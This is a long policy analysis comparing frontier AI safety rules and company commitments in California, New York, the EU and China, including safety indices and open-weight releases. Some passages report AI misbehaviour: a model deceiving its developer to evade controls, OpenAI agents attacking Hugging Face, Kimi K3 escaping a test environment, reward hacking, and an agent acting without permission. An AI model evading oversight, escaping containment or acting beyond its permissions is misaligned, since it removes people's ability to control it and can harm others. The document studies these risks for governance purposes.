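SB 53 therefore makes a company's published promises enforceable, but the company chooses which promises to put in the framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework describes practices that may go further. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds further safeguards. The instruction to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, so California probably couldn't fine OpenAI for ignoring it. Anthropic also handles statutory requirements in separate documents.

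New York has followed California with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

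The European Union's AI Act has lower thresholds than California's law and much higher fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market. The largest known Chinese training runs used roughly twice the EU threshold, so their developers would be subject to these duties if they offered the models in the EU.

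| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
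| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to SB 53's main duties. The law probably works more through publicity and whistleblower protections than through the fine. A fine of three percent of worldwide turnover would be a serious penalty for any laboratory.

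### The San Francisco laboratory, stage by stage

The imaginary laboratory in San Francisco has policies like OpenAI's and plans to sell its model in Europe. It needs no licence to begin training, and no American or European law caps the computing power it may use. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, much as China's generative AI measures do. It also excludes models built solely for scientific research. Despite these exemptions, the laboratory must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which may well be before training ends.

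The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories should continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest European practice comes to a rule for stopping a training run, but signing is voluntary and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

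OpenAI's own procedures during training are stricter than the law. Help Net Security reports that the company's systems now monitor models for attempts to steal data or get round safeguards. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. IT之家 reports that since the autumn OpenAI has also been able to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

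OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. A laboratory that followed the guidelines would have to justify continuing a run, whereas Chinese rules leave the decision to the developer's ethics committee and don't prescribe a test for dangerous capabilities.

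European law requires the laboratory to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. California lets the laboratory choose its tests, as long as it publishes its approach and says how it uses outside evaluators. If the tests showed that the model could break into many well-protected systems without human help, a policy like OpenAI's would require the laboratory to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, though no American law would require this.

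Californian law differs most from Chinese rules in how it treats a laboratory's internal use of its own models. The laboratory must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The laboratory can keep using the model to design its successor while officials read the report.

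Europe's rules are weaker before a model is released. The AI Act's duties depend on putting a model on the market, so they probably don't cover a model used only inside the company. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. These are company procedures, which OpenAI could relax.

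If the laboratory then publishes the weights, California treats this as deployment and requires a public report on the model. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Under OpenAI's policy, releasing weights is a change that may call for a new assessment. None of these rules bans publication outright.

Finally, the laboratory opens its chatbot to the public. In the United States, it has no political test to pass and needs no regulator's approval, though the federal government offers voluntary testing before release. In Europe, the full duties for systemic risk now apply, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Release is much harder for the laboratory in Beijing, though the one in San Francisco faces more questions before this stage, mostly from its own staff.

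### Calls to slow down, and companies that promise less

Axios reported that by August 2026 the leading companies had agreed on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it, but said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". In his 12 September essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see models that are never released, which outside pre-launch tests would miss. How much they could restrain the company depends on what they may publish and whether they can stop anything.

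OpenAI also said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The company said such self-improvement was not happening yet. It still plans to automate much of its research, and it didn't specify in the statement how much human involvement would keep a system from being "fully autonomous".

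On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

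Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later suggested a stricter approach, InfoCom reported on 1 December. They want common standards that limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal came hours after Amodei presented his ideas for legislation on the pace of development. It does not specify who would enforce the limits.

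Some Western developers have promised less. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to it. The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to stop developing a model with critical risks, but covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It did not commit Meta to stop training a model because it might escape human control. xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety, but published its final safety policy in August 2025, missing its own May deadline.

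## What have Chinese laboratories committed to, and what do they do?

Leading Chinese laboratories have promised to test their models and manage the risks, but the best-known ones have not said publicly what result would make them stop. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had not published frontier safety policies. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI have written a framework under which a developer would suspend work on a model that became too dangerous, but no leading Chinese company appears to have adopted it. Several of these companies also publish the weights of their best models, which rules out most of the safeguards a developer can apply after release.

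### The industry alliance's commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories call this "industry self-regulation", but they made the commitments to a body close to the state.

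Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax signed, as did Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. DeepSeek also signed, though its name appears as "DeepQuest" in an English copy of the list. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the first signatories.

The companies made six commitments:

1. Put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of safety, and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
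2. Have experts try to make a model misbehave ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that run the models, and test them for security flaws.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements".

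The first commitment covers training and internal use, which China's chatbot rules mostly don't cover. Under it, companies should also set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but it defines neither. For large models, the second commitment prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. It does not mention biological weapons, hacking or escape from human control.

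AI Frontiers says that the Chinese commitments closely mirror those that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That is a fair description of the promises on safety teams, testing and openness. But the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky, so a company could keep all six Chinese commitments while training a model of any ability.

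The alliance issued a new text on the subject in July 2025. By then, DeepSeek and other signatories had reportedly disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. Observers disagree about whether the new text was a second set of commitments, which companies had not signed, or only a plan for the alliance's own future work. The alliance has also led a separate set of commitments on AI agent safety, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

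### Zhipu's overdue framework

Zhipu was at first the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as third in market share among Chinese companies that sell language models to businesses. The summit's organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and the Carnegie Endowment doubts that lack of interest kept those companies from signing. In February 2025 the British government added more Chinese signatories, including MiniMax, to its list, according to MLex (2025).

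Zhipu had therefore promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that month. Sixteen months later it still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The French company Mistral, another signatory, had not published one either.

The missing framework also weakens Zhipu's promise about intolerably risky models, because the company has not published its definition of "intolerable". Without that definition, outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu has broken the promise.

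### Red lines from Shanghai

In 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety policy. Researchers at the laboratory test models against it. Their first report covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between models.

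The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds in each area. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. A developer can release a model that is below the yellow line, in the green zone, and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control access. Past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. This resembles the halt at OpenAI's Critical threshold, but the Shanghai framework also sets lines for self-replication and collusion.

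In the first report, no model crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. That result is now old, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in hacking. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI, which runs a separate monitoring platform, reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

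The table compares the three documents, using the main parts of a frontier safety policy.

| | Seoul commitments | Industry alliance's commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Each company chooses | None listed for testing | Seven areas in the first test report |
| Threshold | Each company defines intolerable risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines", undefined | Yellow and red lines |
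| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before release or update | By area, against the two lines |
| When to stop | If risks stay above the company's threshold | No clause | Past a red line |
| Who has accepted it | Zhipu, MiniMax and many foreign companies | 17 first signatories | Apparently no leading Chinese company |

The number of companies with a frontier safety policy more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The American evaluation group METR lists 12 such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes policies from Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, but none from a Chinese company.

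### What the companies test

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked for evidence of dangerous-capability tests in technical reports, model documentation and companies' answers to a survey. They gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment and concluded that there was little or nothing to assess. The companies may have tested whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, but they had not published results that satisfied the reviewers.

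The companies had published some safety work. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about "misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Zhipu had some procedures for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models in internal use.

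Chinese companies seem to have done more since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in September that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating on its task, and a new safety department at ByteDance. It also covered Moonshot's steps to curb offensive hacking by Kimi, which may have been a response to the joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3.

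The GLM-5.3 release is the closest known Chinese parallel to OpenAI's delays. A staged release gives trusted users time to look for dangerous behaviour, but it can also serve a commercial purpose, and it is not publicly established that a bad test result led Zhipu to hold anything back. Any delay was short, as the full weights were public by 23 September, according to Zhou Li (2026), writing on a Shanghai news site.

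Zhou also notes that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and calls this the best result in the world, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Chinese models are still months behind on broader tests, so this one score does not show that Zhipu has caught up. Zhou presents the score purely as an achievement, but at a company with a policy like OpenAI's, it would prompt staff to ask whether the model needed more safeguards before release.

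### Who else tests Chinese models?

CAICT tests models as well as collecting safety commitments. In November 2025 it published a report on AI safety and found that most of the coding models it had tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. In February 2026 it revised its safety benchmark, which now covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI. A body under a Chinese ministry can therefore test for some of the dangers that the chatbot rules leave out.

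CAICT later invited companies to register for its first round of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Participation is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model could stay away. However, the ministry that oversees CAICT also oversees AI ethics review, so officials could easily make the benchmark mandatory.

Concordia AI's platform monitors models without needing an invitation from their developers. At launch it tracked hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it the first Chinese platform to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That finding covered frontier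 models generally, so it doesn't show whether Chinese companies differ from American ones.

Foreign governments also test Chinese models. In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek has released better models since, and the institute belongs to a government competing with China. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got past a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

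### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, including those from AI. For its July 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi from Beijing, then graded the companies. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It did not grade Moonshot.

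| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
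| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in its text but C in its table. DeepSeek's grade had fallen from a D in the previous edition, and Zhipu's had fallen from a D to a D-.

The three leading American laboratories did much better than the Chinese companies overall, but the gap varies by category. On current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba came close to OpenAI and beat Meta and xAI. Their worst results were for risk assessment, where published tests count most, and for plans to control very powerful AI, where no company did well. The grades for xAI and Mistral show that some Western companies do very little on safety.

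The reviewers said that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected the regulations they operate under and showed little leadership on safety by the companies themselves. They described complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of an existential risk. That criticism is harsh but reasonable, because Chinese regulators have not told laboratories what to do if a model resists control, and a laboratory that waits for their instructions has no plan for that situation.

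The institute's grades partly reflect its own agenda. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, but a company could reasonably oppose that call and still test its models well. The panel also graded companies against absolute standards using mostly public evidence. The grades are more useful for comparing what companies disclose than for measuring how dangerous their models are.

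### After the weights are public

Open-weight release is common in China. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of capable models. This practice determines which safeguards can still work after a model is released.

While a laboratory keeps a model's weights private, every request goes through its own computers, so it can block suspicious accounts, screen questions and answers with a second AI system, fix a flaw quickly or switch the model off. It can't do any of this to a downloaded copy. It also can't see how that copy is used, so it may never learn that a safeguard has failed.

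*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those 11 days Moonshot could still respond to whatever users discovered, but after publishing the weights it could do so only on its own service.

Limits on an open model therefore have to come before publication. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, make refusals harder to remove, delay publication or keep the weights private. Licence terms won't stop a criminal, although they may influence a law-abiding company. Few people own enough chips to run a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and this gives some protection. A government or a well-funded criminal group could still run it, and smaller models tend to catch up in capability.

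The Chinese government has so far allowed these releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference the day after K3's announcement. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he urged the audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that officials may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the risks, which could mean stricter treatment for the most capable models.

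### The case for open weights

Chinese developers say that openness helps defenders. Security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in because more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times. This is good evidence for the developers' argument, since the safeguards on closed models hindered the investigation of a real AI attack.

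The argument is strongest for hacking, where the same ability helps one person break into a system and another repair it. It is much weaker for biological weapons. Doctors can't patch the human body the way engineers patch software, so a model that explains how to make a pathogen helps attackers more than defenders. A developer who relies on this argument still needs to know which dangerous abilities a model has before publishing it.

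Openness also makes independent testing easier. Anyone with enough chips can examine an open model without asking its developer, while outside researchers usually need a company's cooperation to study a closed one in depth. This partly compensates for the lack of published tests by Chinese companies. But unless the company shares the model early, outsiders can start testing only after its release, when it can no longer be withdrawn.

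Supporters also see open models as public goods, especially for countries that can't afford to train their own. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, raises the public-goods question alongside the safety risks. The companies have commercial motives too. Sharma argues that they give away the weights to sell cloud services and other products around them. Meinhardt and Nong's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) calls the long-term viability of such strategies uncertain and says that government support has been substantial but might not last. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers five possible explanations and says that several may be true at once. A company could therefore stop publishing weights for business reasons unrelated to safety.

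### Self-improving AI

The clearest Chinese statement about recursive self-improvement is Tang Jie's announcement to Zhipu's staff in July 2026. According to Mint, he called the work the "Touch High Project" and promised safety spending alongside it, including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions.

That would be a serious investment in safety, if Zhipu makes it. Better knowledge of a model's reasoning could help staff notice deception before the model designs its successor. But Tang is not reported to have made the project conditional on the safety work. Zhipu could, for example, commit to not letting a model run research alone until its staff can detect sabotage. Without such a condition, the company could fall behind on safety and continue the project anyway. OpenAI has at least stated one in principle, though vaguely.

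Tang may not be typical. Brian Tse of Concordia AI has said that the Chinese AI community is less focused than the American one on AGI timelines and self-improvement, and more interested in practical applications, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent says he aims to build a long-term AGI organisation, which doesn't necessarily mean self-improving models. But Zhipu says it is trying to develop such models, and a single well-funded laboratory can make the attempt even if others don't.

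### Could the tests be unpublished?

This evidence may reflect only what the Chinese companies disclose. DeepSeek, for example, might test its models for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice using mainly public evidence. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

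The objection has some merit. American companies have strong reasons to publish, including Californian and European law, whereas Chinese companies answer mainly to officials. The institute suggests that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary promises, so it gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. Chinese companies' disclosures to the industry alliance, and CAICT's assessments, also show that some safety work does not appear in the documents foreigners usually read.

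State filing replaces some published testing, because officials see a chatbot's test results before launch, even though the public doesn't. This may be a stricter check for forbidden content and discrimination than any American company faces. But filing doesn't cover the dangerous abilities at issue here, and a laboratory can skip it by publishing a model's weights without offering a chatbot.

Secret tests could still make a model safer if the laboratory acted on the results, but they would give outsiders no reassurance, including competitors deciding whether to slow down. Published tests are not enough either. The index's reviewers noted that outside testers finished examining OpenAI's models only after a period of broad internal use, so the riskiest stage for self-improvement had gone largely unchecked even at one of the most open companies.
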